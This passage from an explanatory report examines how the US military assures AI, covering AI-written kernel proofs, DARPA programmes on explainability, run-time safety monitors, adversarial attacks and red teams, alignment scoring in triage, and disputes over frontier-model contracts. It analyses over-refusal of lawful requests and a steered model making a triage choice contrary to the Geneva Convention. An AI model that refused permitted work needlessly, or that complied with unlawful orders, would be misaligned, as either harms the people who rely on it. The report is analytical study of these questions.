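One panel at the conference discussed a deadlock that had also arisen with the Orange Book. Companies will not invest in formal verification without a market, the market will not grow until authorities require verification, and authorities will not require it until the tools and workforce are mature. European regulators may act first. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, reported that she had proposed including formal verification in a draft European standard for operating systems, and that the draft now accepts it as a way to meet some security requirements.

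The sponsors of the kernel's proofs are also no longer all American or all military. According to Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, the British centre paid for proofs on a newer type of processor, which were completed in August 2026. DARPA is paying to extend a proof about real-time scheduling, and Germany's cyber agency is funding a version for computers with several processor cores. All three sponsors are government bodies.

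### When AI writes the proof

Proofs now take much less human effort because AI can write them. GPT-4 failed to prove four out of five theorems in *Selene*, an early benchmark of fairly easy theorems from seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of a broader set. The system suggests one proof step at a time, repairs steps that the proof checker rejects, and drops any approach for which another tool finds a counterexample. Experts who worked with it spent 71% less effort on writing proofs, on average.

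By autumn 2026, AI had written the proof of a whole operating system kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used coding agents to verify xv6, a kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and its proof has about 1.6 million. The proof covers the compiled instructions, several processor cores running at once, and power failures at any moment. The work took 102 days, including developing a new proof framework, and exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

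If both researchers worked on it every day, they verified about 33 lines of code per person per day. The seL4 team verified about two, counting the nine person-years spent on methods and tools. The comparison is rough, because the two proofs cover different properties and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on twenty years of other people's tools. Even so, the labour per line fell by a factor of about 15. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also verified existing code that nobody had written with proof in mind, which Fisher and her colleagues had advised against in 2017 because it was too hard.

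In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption, and estimated that supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. Researchers in PROVERS are building agents that write models, contracts, code and tests for seL4 systems, with people reviewing the work at set points.

A proof checker makes it fairly safe to rely on AI for writing proofs, because it rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. It does not check whether the theorem is the one the user needed. Philipp found defects that the prover could not detect and that took tests or human review to resolve. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI turned written proofs into about 2,000 lines of checkable proof for $140. The human reviewers concentrated on whether the definitions and theorem statements were right.

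The xv6 theorem shows how much depends on that choice. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem allows the computer to print those words or one of several listed error messages. It also allows the computer to print nothing, because it covers only what the system must never do. The theorem does not establish that one program cannot learn another's data, the property the Pentagon first paid to prove in the 1970s. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge both limits. They designed the main specifications themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

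Proofs that take little work could therefore remove much of the Pentagon's reason for verifying only a small kernel and isolating the rest. They help much less with the isolated camera software. On the HACMS quadcopter, that software only had to find objects of a given colour, which an engineer can define exactly. Nobody knows how to define as exactly what an enemy vehicle looks like in a picture.

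## DARPA programmes for systems that learn

Software that recognises vehicles in pictures is now usually a *neural network*, a program that turns a picture into an answer through millions of multiplications and additions. Engineers collect labelled pictures and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in the network until most of its answers match the labels, instead of giving it rules about turrets or wheels. The code that does the arithmetic is short, and a team like seL4's could prove it correct. But the proof would show only that the code multiplies and adds properly, because what the network has learned about tanks is in its numbers.

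To prove more, the team would need a specification that gives the right answer for every possible picture. The labelled examples are the closest substitute, but they cover almost none of the possible pictures. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Testers can measure accuracy on pictures held back from training, but the result applies only to similar pictures, and an enemy can repaint its vehicles. Parnas had raised the same objection to missile defence, arguing that nobody could specify decoys they had never seen.

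Proof is still possible when a network's inputs have a plain meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could state in numbers what it should advise in a given situation. They can't define "civilian" this way for a photograph, because no single pixel has that meaning. Most of DARPA's programmes in this field have therefore looked for properties that people can check without first defining the right answer for every input.

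| Programme | Announced | Property | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2016 | Users understand why the system gave an answer | User studies |
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | The system stays within safe limits | Proofs and run-time monitors |
| GARD | 2019 | Altered inputs do not fool the system | Trial attacks |
| In the Moment (ITM) | 2022 | Decisions resemble those of a trusted person | Alignment scores and blind comparisons |
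| ANSR | 2022 | Conclusions follow from rules that engineers can inspect | Proofs and demonstrations |
| ASIMOV | 2024 | A weapon behaves ethically in a given scenario | Simulated missions |
| AI Quantified (AIQ) | 2024 | The system has a stated capability | Mathematical guarantees |
| SABER | 2025 | AI in battlefield equipment withstands attack | Red teams |

### Explanations for users

XAI was partly a response to operators trusting a machine without knowing when it fails. If a network labels a picture as a cat, the user should also learn what led to that label. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) says the programme aimed to produce models that are easier to explain but still accurate, and interfaces that make the explanations clear to users.

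*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one team's test of its explanations in a small game built on StarCraft II. Participants played alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of how it behaved. The helper had weaknesses, so players did better if they knew when to rely on it. The explanations improved the players' understanding of the helper and their performance with it. The team found no significant improvement without explanations, which makes it less likely that practice alone produced the gain.

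Results across the whole programme were more mixed. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues, who had worked on XAI at DARPA and elsewhere, reported that users generally preferred systems that explained themselves. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need them. The effort of reading them could also make performance worse, which is a serious limitation for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide.

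### A monitor and a simpler controller

Assured Autonomy instead aimed to limit the damage a network could do. Its main technique, *run-time assurance*, builds on a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller that nobody can verify runs the system, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A verified *monitor* checks the system several times a second and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it.

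Suppose a neural network drives an uncrewed truck towards a boundary it must not cross, and the simple controller can only brake. The truck is *d* metres from the boundary, moving at *v* metres per second. The monitor runs every *T* seconds, the truck can accelerate at up to *A*, and the brakes slow it at a rate *b*. In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check, so the monitor leaves it in control only if

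*d* > *vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the truck could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, with checks every half second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 4, the total is 5 + 0.25 + 15.1, or about 20.4 metres.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the door lock. If the truck can still stop in time at one check and the inequality holds, it will also be able to stop in time at the next check, whatever the network does. If the inequality fails, the monitor brakes at once, while there is still room to stop. The truck therefore never crosses the boundary, and the proof requires no assumptions about the network. The monitor does reduce performance somewhat, because a truck at that speed needs only 12.5 metres to stop and the monitor sometimes intervenes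 about 8 metres earlier than necessary.

In 2020, Darren Cofer, who had worked on HACMS, and his colleagues demonstrated a fuller version with a network that steered a taxiing aircraft. Their monitors kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

However, the monitor needs a measurement of the distance *d*. If that measurement comes only from a second neural network attached to a camera, the proof depends on the kind of component it was meant to avoid. The simple controller also needs a safe action to take, and an aircraft in flight cannot just stop. Most importantly, somebody must be able to define the limit, which is easy for a boundary, as in HACMS, but not for the choice of targets.

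ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) is meant to extend checking to a system's decisions by combining neural networks with explicit rules. For example, a network might identify the objects in a street, and a rule-based program might then find a route that avoids all the people. Engineers can verify the second step, but its result is still wrong if the network mistakes a person for a lamp post.

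### Attacks and guarantees

In 2013 researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network give a completely different answer. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) funded defences against such attacks and tools for testing them. A typical property is that the network's answer stays the same for every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. This property is suitable for proof because it can be stated without defining what, for example, a tank looks like. But this also means that a network can satisfy it without being accurate, for instance by labelling every picture "tank".

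The formal property also covers only small changes. An enemy could instead stick a brightly patterned patch on a vehicle, so GARD's researchers collected photographs of such patches and built a shared platform for trying attacks and defences. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) goes further by setting up a red team to attack AI in military equipment under realistic conditions, again shifting DARPA's focus from how well a machine works to whether an enemy can make it fail.

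AIQ has the most ambitious mathematical aim. According to Granted AI, a listing of research grants, AIQ researchers are testing whether mathematics and better measurement can guarantee an AI system's capabilities, including when they will and will not appear. If they succeed, buyers would have something like the AGREE reliability tests, but for skills, and would still not know whether the system uses those skills well.

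### In the Moment: decisions without a right answer

In the Moment is one of the two programmes closest to what AI researchers call alignment. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) defines difficult decisions as those made under uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values, where trusted people disagree and no right answer exists. The first example was triage, in which a medic with too few supplies chooses whom to treat first.

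DARPA borrowed the method for its In the Moment (ITM) programme from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ's edge is, so researchers compare a computer's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. ITM was to collect the decisions of trusted people and see where an algorithm's decisions fall among them.

The programme also defines trust in an unusual way, as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*). Matt Turek, who managed ITM, contrasted this definition with error rates and other technical measures. The delegation could be complete, since the programme announcement refers to "human off-the-loop decision-making", in which nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect (quoted in Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm*).

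DARPA (2023) chose Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure how people make decisions, and Kitware and Parallax to build algorithms that decide in similar ways. Their work uses *attributes*, traits that might explain why two competent medics choose differently. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios in which each choice is labelled as high or low in some attribute. Its six attributes are following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing care, utilitarianism and "moral desert", the idea that some patients deserve treatment more than others.

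*ALIGN* (2025) describes a scenario with an injured thief and a less badly injured person who had tried to stop the thief. A language model with no target chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were more severe. When the researchers instructed it to give high weight to moral desert, it chose the other person, citing that person's greater "moral merit".

The example shows that the method can change decisions, and that an aligned decision may be bad. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. A medic who treats his own side's lightly wounded before a dying enemy breaks that rule, and an algorithm that perfectly matched his decisions would break it too.

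### Scoring alignment

ITM's contractors have used two kinds of score. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes Kitware's method, in which the target for each attribute is a number between 0 and 1. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute, and the algorithm then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target. If treating the thief rates 0.1 for moral desert and treating the other person rates 0.9, the algorithm selects the other person when the target is 0.8. Its alignment accuracy is the percentage of cases in which it picks the option whose *labelled* values are closest to the target.

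A single number hides how consistent a person is. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, therefore describe each person by a probability distribution, which shows how often they make choices of each kind. They compare it with the algorithm's distribution using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, this is

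JSD = H(*M*) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)]

where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

If a medic chooses to save the largest number of patients in 80% of cases, an algorithm that does so in 90% of cases has a divergence of 0.014 from the medic, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.278. The lower score means the first algorithm is much better aligned with the medic. But the score compares only how often each makes that choice, not whether they make it in the same cases. An algorithm that also makes it in 80% of cases has a divergence of 0, even though it could disagree with the medic in as many as four out of ten cases.

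### Did people delegate to aligned algorithms?

Cohn and colleagues, most of them at Soar Technology, tested whether alignment predicts trust. Participants made triage decisions, then saw the decisions of unnamed decision-makers and rated how much they trusted them, without knowing which were AI. The tests covered two attributes, the tendency to try to save the most lives and the tendency to favour patients who are likely to recover well.

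| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| First trial, 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics | Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute |
| Full evaluation, with clearer scenarios | Alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but results for quality of recovery were weak or inconsistent |
| The same evaluation, rescored with a new method | Alignment predicted trust and delegation for both |

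The failure of the first trial is weak evidence against the idea, because the researchers used about 12 decisions per attribute after estimating that they needed 30 to 50 to describe a person accurately. Such noisy measurements could hide a real effect. The final row is also weak evidence, though in favour, because the scoring method was chosen after seeing the results. That is a reasonable way to develop a method, but only a new experiment can test it. The result for saving lives is the most convincing of the three, but it rests on only six decisions per scenario.

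*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate ITM pilot study of 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants saw a decision-maker that had made either the same choice as they had in a similar case or the opposite one. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. But the correlations between agreement and trust were only 0.15 and 0.22 in the two groups of participants, so agreement accounted for about 2 to 5% of the variation in trust.

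Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI, but their regression does not support this. The estimated benefit was larger for people who disagreed, and the difference was not statistically significant. ITM and XAI may address complementary problems, as Smith and colleagues suggest, but this experiment does not establish how explanations and agreement interact.

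Even a strong link between alignment and trust would not show that the trust was justified. If people delegate to an algorithm because it decides as they do, it will make the same mistakes they would, but faster. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should also weigh how accurate an agent's beliefs are and which actions it can take. By that reasoning, a person should delegate every kind of problem only with nearly perfect alignment and complete confidence in the agent's knowledge. Accuracy matters even in the cases ITM is for, where DARPA could argue that it is undefined because there is no right answer. The choice between two patients has no right answer, but it depends on facts the agent can get wrong, such as which patient is bleeding faster.

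DARPA had planned for the second phase to cover disasters with mass casualties, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the phase moved to cybersecurity when it began in April 2025. In that field, a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a service running. The target for how often people prefer the aligned algorithm to an unaligned one also rose, from 60% to 85%. Kitware says the first phase showed that alignment increases trust, which is a stronger claim than Soar Technology's mixed results support. DARPA was still treating the link as a hypothesis in September 2025. Its *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for companies that might study the problem, acknowledged, "We need to understand what to align to."

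### ASIMOV: grading the ethics of a weapon

ITM compares an algorithm with a person, whereas ASIMOV compares a weapon's behaviour with written principles. DARPA's solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. The benchmarks start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). Contractors break each principle into smaller requirements until they reach something a simulation can record, such as whether the weapon checked the list of forbidden targets or can disengage when ordered.

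The programme produces the benchmark, a simulator that generates many versions of a mission, and a prototype scale for reporting the results, called *autonomy readiness levels*. DARPA (2024) stresses that ASIMOV is not building weapons or the algorithms that control them. The solicitation also rules out a formal standard, though later programmes could base one on the work. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

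HACMS treated every authorised command as legitimate. ASIMOV is a real change because its tests include the laws of war and, in the second phase, orders that raise dilemmas under those laws. But adherence to the commander's intent is also a central value, and under the solicitation, contractors propose how to weight the parts of the score.

DARPA set numerical targets for the benchmark itself:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
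|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test situations the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of slightly varied trials that return the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far contractors can cut the number of inputs | none | not yet set |

These are sensible engineering targets, but meeting them does little to show that a benchmark is valid. In the solicitation's worked example, repeatability is the share of similar trials that get the same score, so a benchmark that gave every weapon the highest score would reach 100%. The "correct" level must be judged separately, and the programme relies on government testers and an outside advisory group on ethics and law to do this.

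In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose rating each proposed use of a weapon with a number for legal compliance and optional letters for conduct that exceeds legal requirements. A 0 means that the use is illegal, and a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as defined by a military lawyer. The letter A means that the weapon deliberately reduces civilian harm further than the law demands. The scheme, which Lockheed Martin is helping to develop, reports the legal judgement separately instead of including it in an average. In their example, a drone has permission to attack an enemy convoy, but a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi are close by.

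Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, rely more on automatic scoring. Several of them work at Kitware, an ASIMOV contractor, and their benchmark closely follows ASIMOV's design. It breaks the five principles into 135 measurable observations. Each has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the score for a run is the difficulty of the *easiest* observation that the system passed. A separate figure, called confidence, gives the share it passed. Their example has three observations:

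| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 30 | passed | failed |
| Difficulty 50 | passed | passed |
| Difficulty 80 | passed | passed |
| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

Diller and colleagues note that failing the easiest task raises the score from 30 to 50, so they report both figures. But an official who asked only for a minimum score would reward some failures.

How REBAR defines ethical difficulty is also debatable. In its vehicle-detection example, difficulty depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. Finding an object in an open field in clear weather is rated least difficult, and finding one among clutter in the rain is rated most difficult. But fog makes a hospital harder to see without making it harder to decide whether to bomb next to one. Recognising a target is still necessary for sparing civilians, and other REBAR scenarios vary the number of bystanders.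 DARPA had said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical problems separately from how well they detect objects. REBAR can do this by giving the system perfect information about what is in the scene, so that testers can examine its reasoning alone.

### Money and later use

The published figures are for single contracts rather than whole programmes. Kitware received $11.5 million for its part in ITM (Kitware, 2023), and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024) reports $8 million for CoVar, one of seven ASIMOV contractors. For comparison, the Pentagon's LOCK computer had cost about $23 million by 1992, unadjusted for inflation. These figures are too few to rank DARPA's priorities, but they show that it has spent millions of dollars on properties close to alignment.

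GARD has the clearest record of later use. In 2024 DARPA began passing its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the services adopt AI. The tools let a buyer test for weaknesses but do not oblige anyone to do so. Run-time assurance, by contrast, appears in a drone standard first published in 2017 by the civilian body ASTM International. Cofer's team built its demonstration to follow that standard, so the requirement came before the DARPA results. Under the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "traceable", staff should understand the technology, a similar aim to XAI's, but the principle includes no test of whether they do.

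Neither ITM nor ASIMOV appears to have produced a requirement for a fielded system. Both were originally scheduled to finish around the end of 2026. Aerospace America reported that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said "some 70%" of the agency's programmes miss their targets. Meanwhile, the armed forces have been buying general-purpose AI models from commercial suppliers, under contract terms that do not depend on either programme's scores.

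## Frontier AI models: what the Pentagon asks of its suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, American developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, a news outlet, obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They had developed their models mainly for civilians and trained them to decline requests that seemed dangerous. The Pentagon now mostly has to ask for changes to an existing product, whereas the Army could tell ENIAC's engineers what it wanted before they built anything.

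It has done so through texts that differ in legal force. A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it, a defence secretary can rewrite a policy, and a bill is not binding until it becomes law.

| Text | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing of major weapons before full production | Law | In force since the 1980s |
| Ethical principles for AI (2020) | Pentagon policy | Officials have orders to bring older guidance into line with the 2026 strategy |
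| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2023) | Pentagon policy | The President has ordered an update |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | Pentagon policy | In force |
| National security memorandum on AI (June 2026) | Presidential order | In force |
| "Minimal refusal rates" for OpenAI's models | Contract wording reported in the press | Both parties deny that the final contract contains it |
| Senate rules for autonomous weapons and military AI | Draft bill | Apparently not passed |

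### Five principles and a directive

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the ethical principles in February 2020 on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders. Under them, military AI should be:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgement and remain answerable for what the system does.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
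- **Reliable:** each system has an explicit, well-defined use, and the Pentagon tests its safety, security and effectiveness in that use.
- **Governable:** the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

These aims are broad, and none has a pass mark. The rules for weapons are more exact. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions.

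Senior officials have to approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against very fast attacks, an exemption that probably covers a system like Patriot. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official stressed to Breaking Defense (2023) when the new version came out.

The directive has a gap in how it covers frontier models. If a model ranks a hundred possible targets and an officer approves the first ten, the model has not attacked anything, so it is not an autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. The officer's approval may be a weak check if the officer has only seconds to decide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating a whole *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

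An update might deal with this. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered a revised directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he warned of friendly fire and civilian harm. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

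### The strategy of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, set out its current approach to AI in a six-page memorandum from Hegseth. He wanted an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to lead the effort. One develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and another gives leading commercial models to about three million civilian and military staff. Much of the memorandum concerns what officials should measure.

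| Demand | Measure | Deadline or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The latest models | Days from public release to deployment | 30 days, as "a primary procurement criterion" |
| Objectivity | Benchmarks that the Pentagon's AI office will write | Due by 9 April 2026, also as a primary criterion |
| No limits from suppliers on lawful uses | "Any lawful use" wording in AI contracts | Due by 8 July 2026 |
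| Speed in the leading projects | Deployment velocity and cycle time | Monthly reports to senior officials |
| Value to users | How much staff use a system, and its effect on missions | The main basis for future funding |

Only objectivity comes close to being an alignment property. Hegseth described it as giving "objectively truthful responses" without ideological "tuning", which could mean either factual accuracy or political neutrality. A benchmark of factual questions with known answers would test accuracy, while a benchmark for political slant would need somebody to decide what a neutral answer is. Hegseth left the choice between the two to the AI office.

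The 30-day rule leaves little time to gather evidence of anything else. Suppose the Pentagon wanted to show that a model makes some serious mistake less than once in a million answers. The reasoning behind the AGREE reliability tests would require about 2.3 million consecutive answers without that mistake. A computer can collect them in 30 days at 53 a minute, but somebody has to judge them. A reviewer who spends a minute on each answer, eight hours a day for 20 working days, gets through 9,600, so the Pentagon would need about 240 reviewers for one kind of mistake. If three million people each asked one question a day, a model that just met the standard would still make the mistake about three times a day.

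Suppliers test their models before release, and a second AI model can grade some of the answers, though someone then has to check its grading. Choosing the test questions is harder, because the 2020 principle of reliability depends on a well-defined use that testers can imitate, and a general-purpose model available to three million people doesn't have one. A new model also comes out every few months, and much of the evidence about the old one then no longer applies.

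Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it is unclear what he meant by "alignment". AI researchers use the word for whether AI systems do what people intend, and critics of military AI can easily read the sentence as indifference to that. He may instead have been thinking of poor coordination among offices, since elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "align" only for keeping plans and guidance consistent with each other. On either reading he set no upper limit on the risk, whereas Carl Walske specified in 1968 how much risk of accidental nuclear detonation he would accept.

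Hegseth's passage on "blockers" is ambiguous too. He called for the removal of blockers to data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Grammatically, "blockers to" testing are things that get in the way of tests, but "other policies" implies that testing is itself one of the policies that slow things down. Under the memorandum, a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. This would allow the board to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is not in a statute and which the memorandum does not exempt, though it doesn't mean the board has done so.

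The Pentagon has good reason to evaluate frontier models quickly. If an evaluation took five years, as Blacker's did under the Orange Book, the model would be obsolete by the time it was approved. Hegseth's approach was to give AI to operators and collect their reactions "within days not years". This works well for faults that users notice and survive. It would have helped much less with the fault in Patriot's clock, which crews did not notice until a missile got through.

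### "Minimal refusal rates"

A supplier can limit a military customer's use of a model through the contract, through training, or by keeping the power to change or cut off the service. "Any lawful use" addresses the contractual limits but does not stop a model from declining a request because of its training, which AI developers call a *refusal*.

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that the Pentagon had also sought to reduce refusals. One of the released documents was an amended version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. Under it, OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which are "designed for national security use cases" and "have minimal refusal rates". The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

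OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to this. An OpenAI spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the wording is not in any active contract with the company.

There are reasons to hesitate before accepting the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper shows that on 6 February OpenAI agreed to the contents of a version of P00003. The government's own lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew this within hours, and days later wrote that it was not the final version. Neither side has released the text that they say is correct. A later amendment, which OpenAI signed on 27 February to put its models on classified networks, has a section with the same heading, but the government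 blacked out everything beneath it. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI in a separate case over copyright.)

The denials may well be true, since mix-ups over drafts are common in large releases of documents. But that hardly affects the question of what the Pentagon wants, because OpenAI itself says the Pentagon wrote the clause and asked for it. It remains uncertain whether the Pentagon got the models it asked for.

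The demand for fewer refusals has an ordinary justification. A military doctor may need to know how a nerve agent works, and a bomb-disposal team has to ask how people build bombs. A civilian model that refuses such questions hinders their work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise airstrikes, and no air force would buy a planning tool that did the same. But a refusal rate is a poor way to specify what the military needs, because it counts all refusals alike. If 20 of 1,000 test requests are unlawful, a model that refuses only those 20 has the same refusal rate as one that answers them and refuses 20 lawful requests.

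| | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 980 | 20 of 20 | 3% |
| Model B | 20 of 980 | 0 of 20 | 2% |

Model B has the lower refusal rate even though it is worse in both respects, refusing twice as many proper requests and complying with every unlawful one. A contract could avoid this by setting separate limits for the two kinds of request. Somebody would then have to decide which test requests are unlawful, and in war that often depends on facts outside the request, such as who is inside a building. But military lawyers make such judgements routinely, and a test could leave out the cases on which they disagree.

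Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". That may go too far, since a model that rarely refuses can still be monitored in other ways. Khlaaf also objected to private companies making decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", a point that helps the Pentagon's case.

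### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its model Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data about people. The Pentagon refused, for a general reason given in the January strategy, where Hegseth required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". On this view, Congress, the courts and the chain of command, not suppliers, decide what the military may do.

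On 27 February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label for suppliers too dangerous to have in government systems. Fortune (2026) called the step highly unusual. A few hours earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly supported Anthropic's position. He then announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon that included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons like those Anthropic had been refused.

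A difference in wording most likely explains why the Pentagon seemed to grant OpenAI what it had just punished another company for requesting. A contract that permits "any lawful use" can still forbid unlawful surveillance, but it can't forbid any surveillance that is lawful. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's terms ultimately permit whatever the government considers legal. Outsiders can't confirm this, because OpenAI has published only extracts. In March, The Intercept (2026) described the company's case to the public as "Trust me", although Altman had by then said that he had negotiated stricter terms.

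Each side has so far won one ruling in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California overturned one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which the government had made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

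The two rulings are compatible, since one was about the government's motive and the other mainly about its security argument. That argument is reasonable in general, because an army that depends on a model during a war needs to know that nobody can alter it. But the same argument would apply to any supplier of frontier models, including the companies whose models the Pentagon kept.

Testing could help resolve Anthropic's argument about weapons, because it concerns reliability. A contract could have allowed autonomous use after a model had passed an agreed test under realistic conditions, but the two sides argued instead about who should decide. The Pentagon could point out that Directive 3000.09 already requires both testing and human judgement. Anthropic could reply that a defence secretary can rewrite the directive, and the President did order a revision a few months later. No test of a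 model can establish how much the government should know about its citizens, so the surveillance part of the dispute really is about who should decide.

### Nobody else's off switch

President Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position in this dispute a general rule. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The government held the codes for the permissive action links that locked nuclear weapons, but with AI it is concerned that a company could control whether the military can use a system.

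The memorandum also names four properties that every military and intelligence AI system should have.

| Property | Definition in the memorandum, shortened |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives |
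| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action |

The definition of reliability nearly matches AGREE's from 1957, but it omits the probability and running time that made AGREE's definition testable. The memorandum required defence and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October, and to prioritise research on all four properties.

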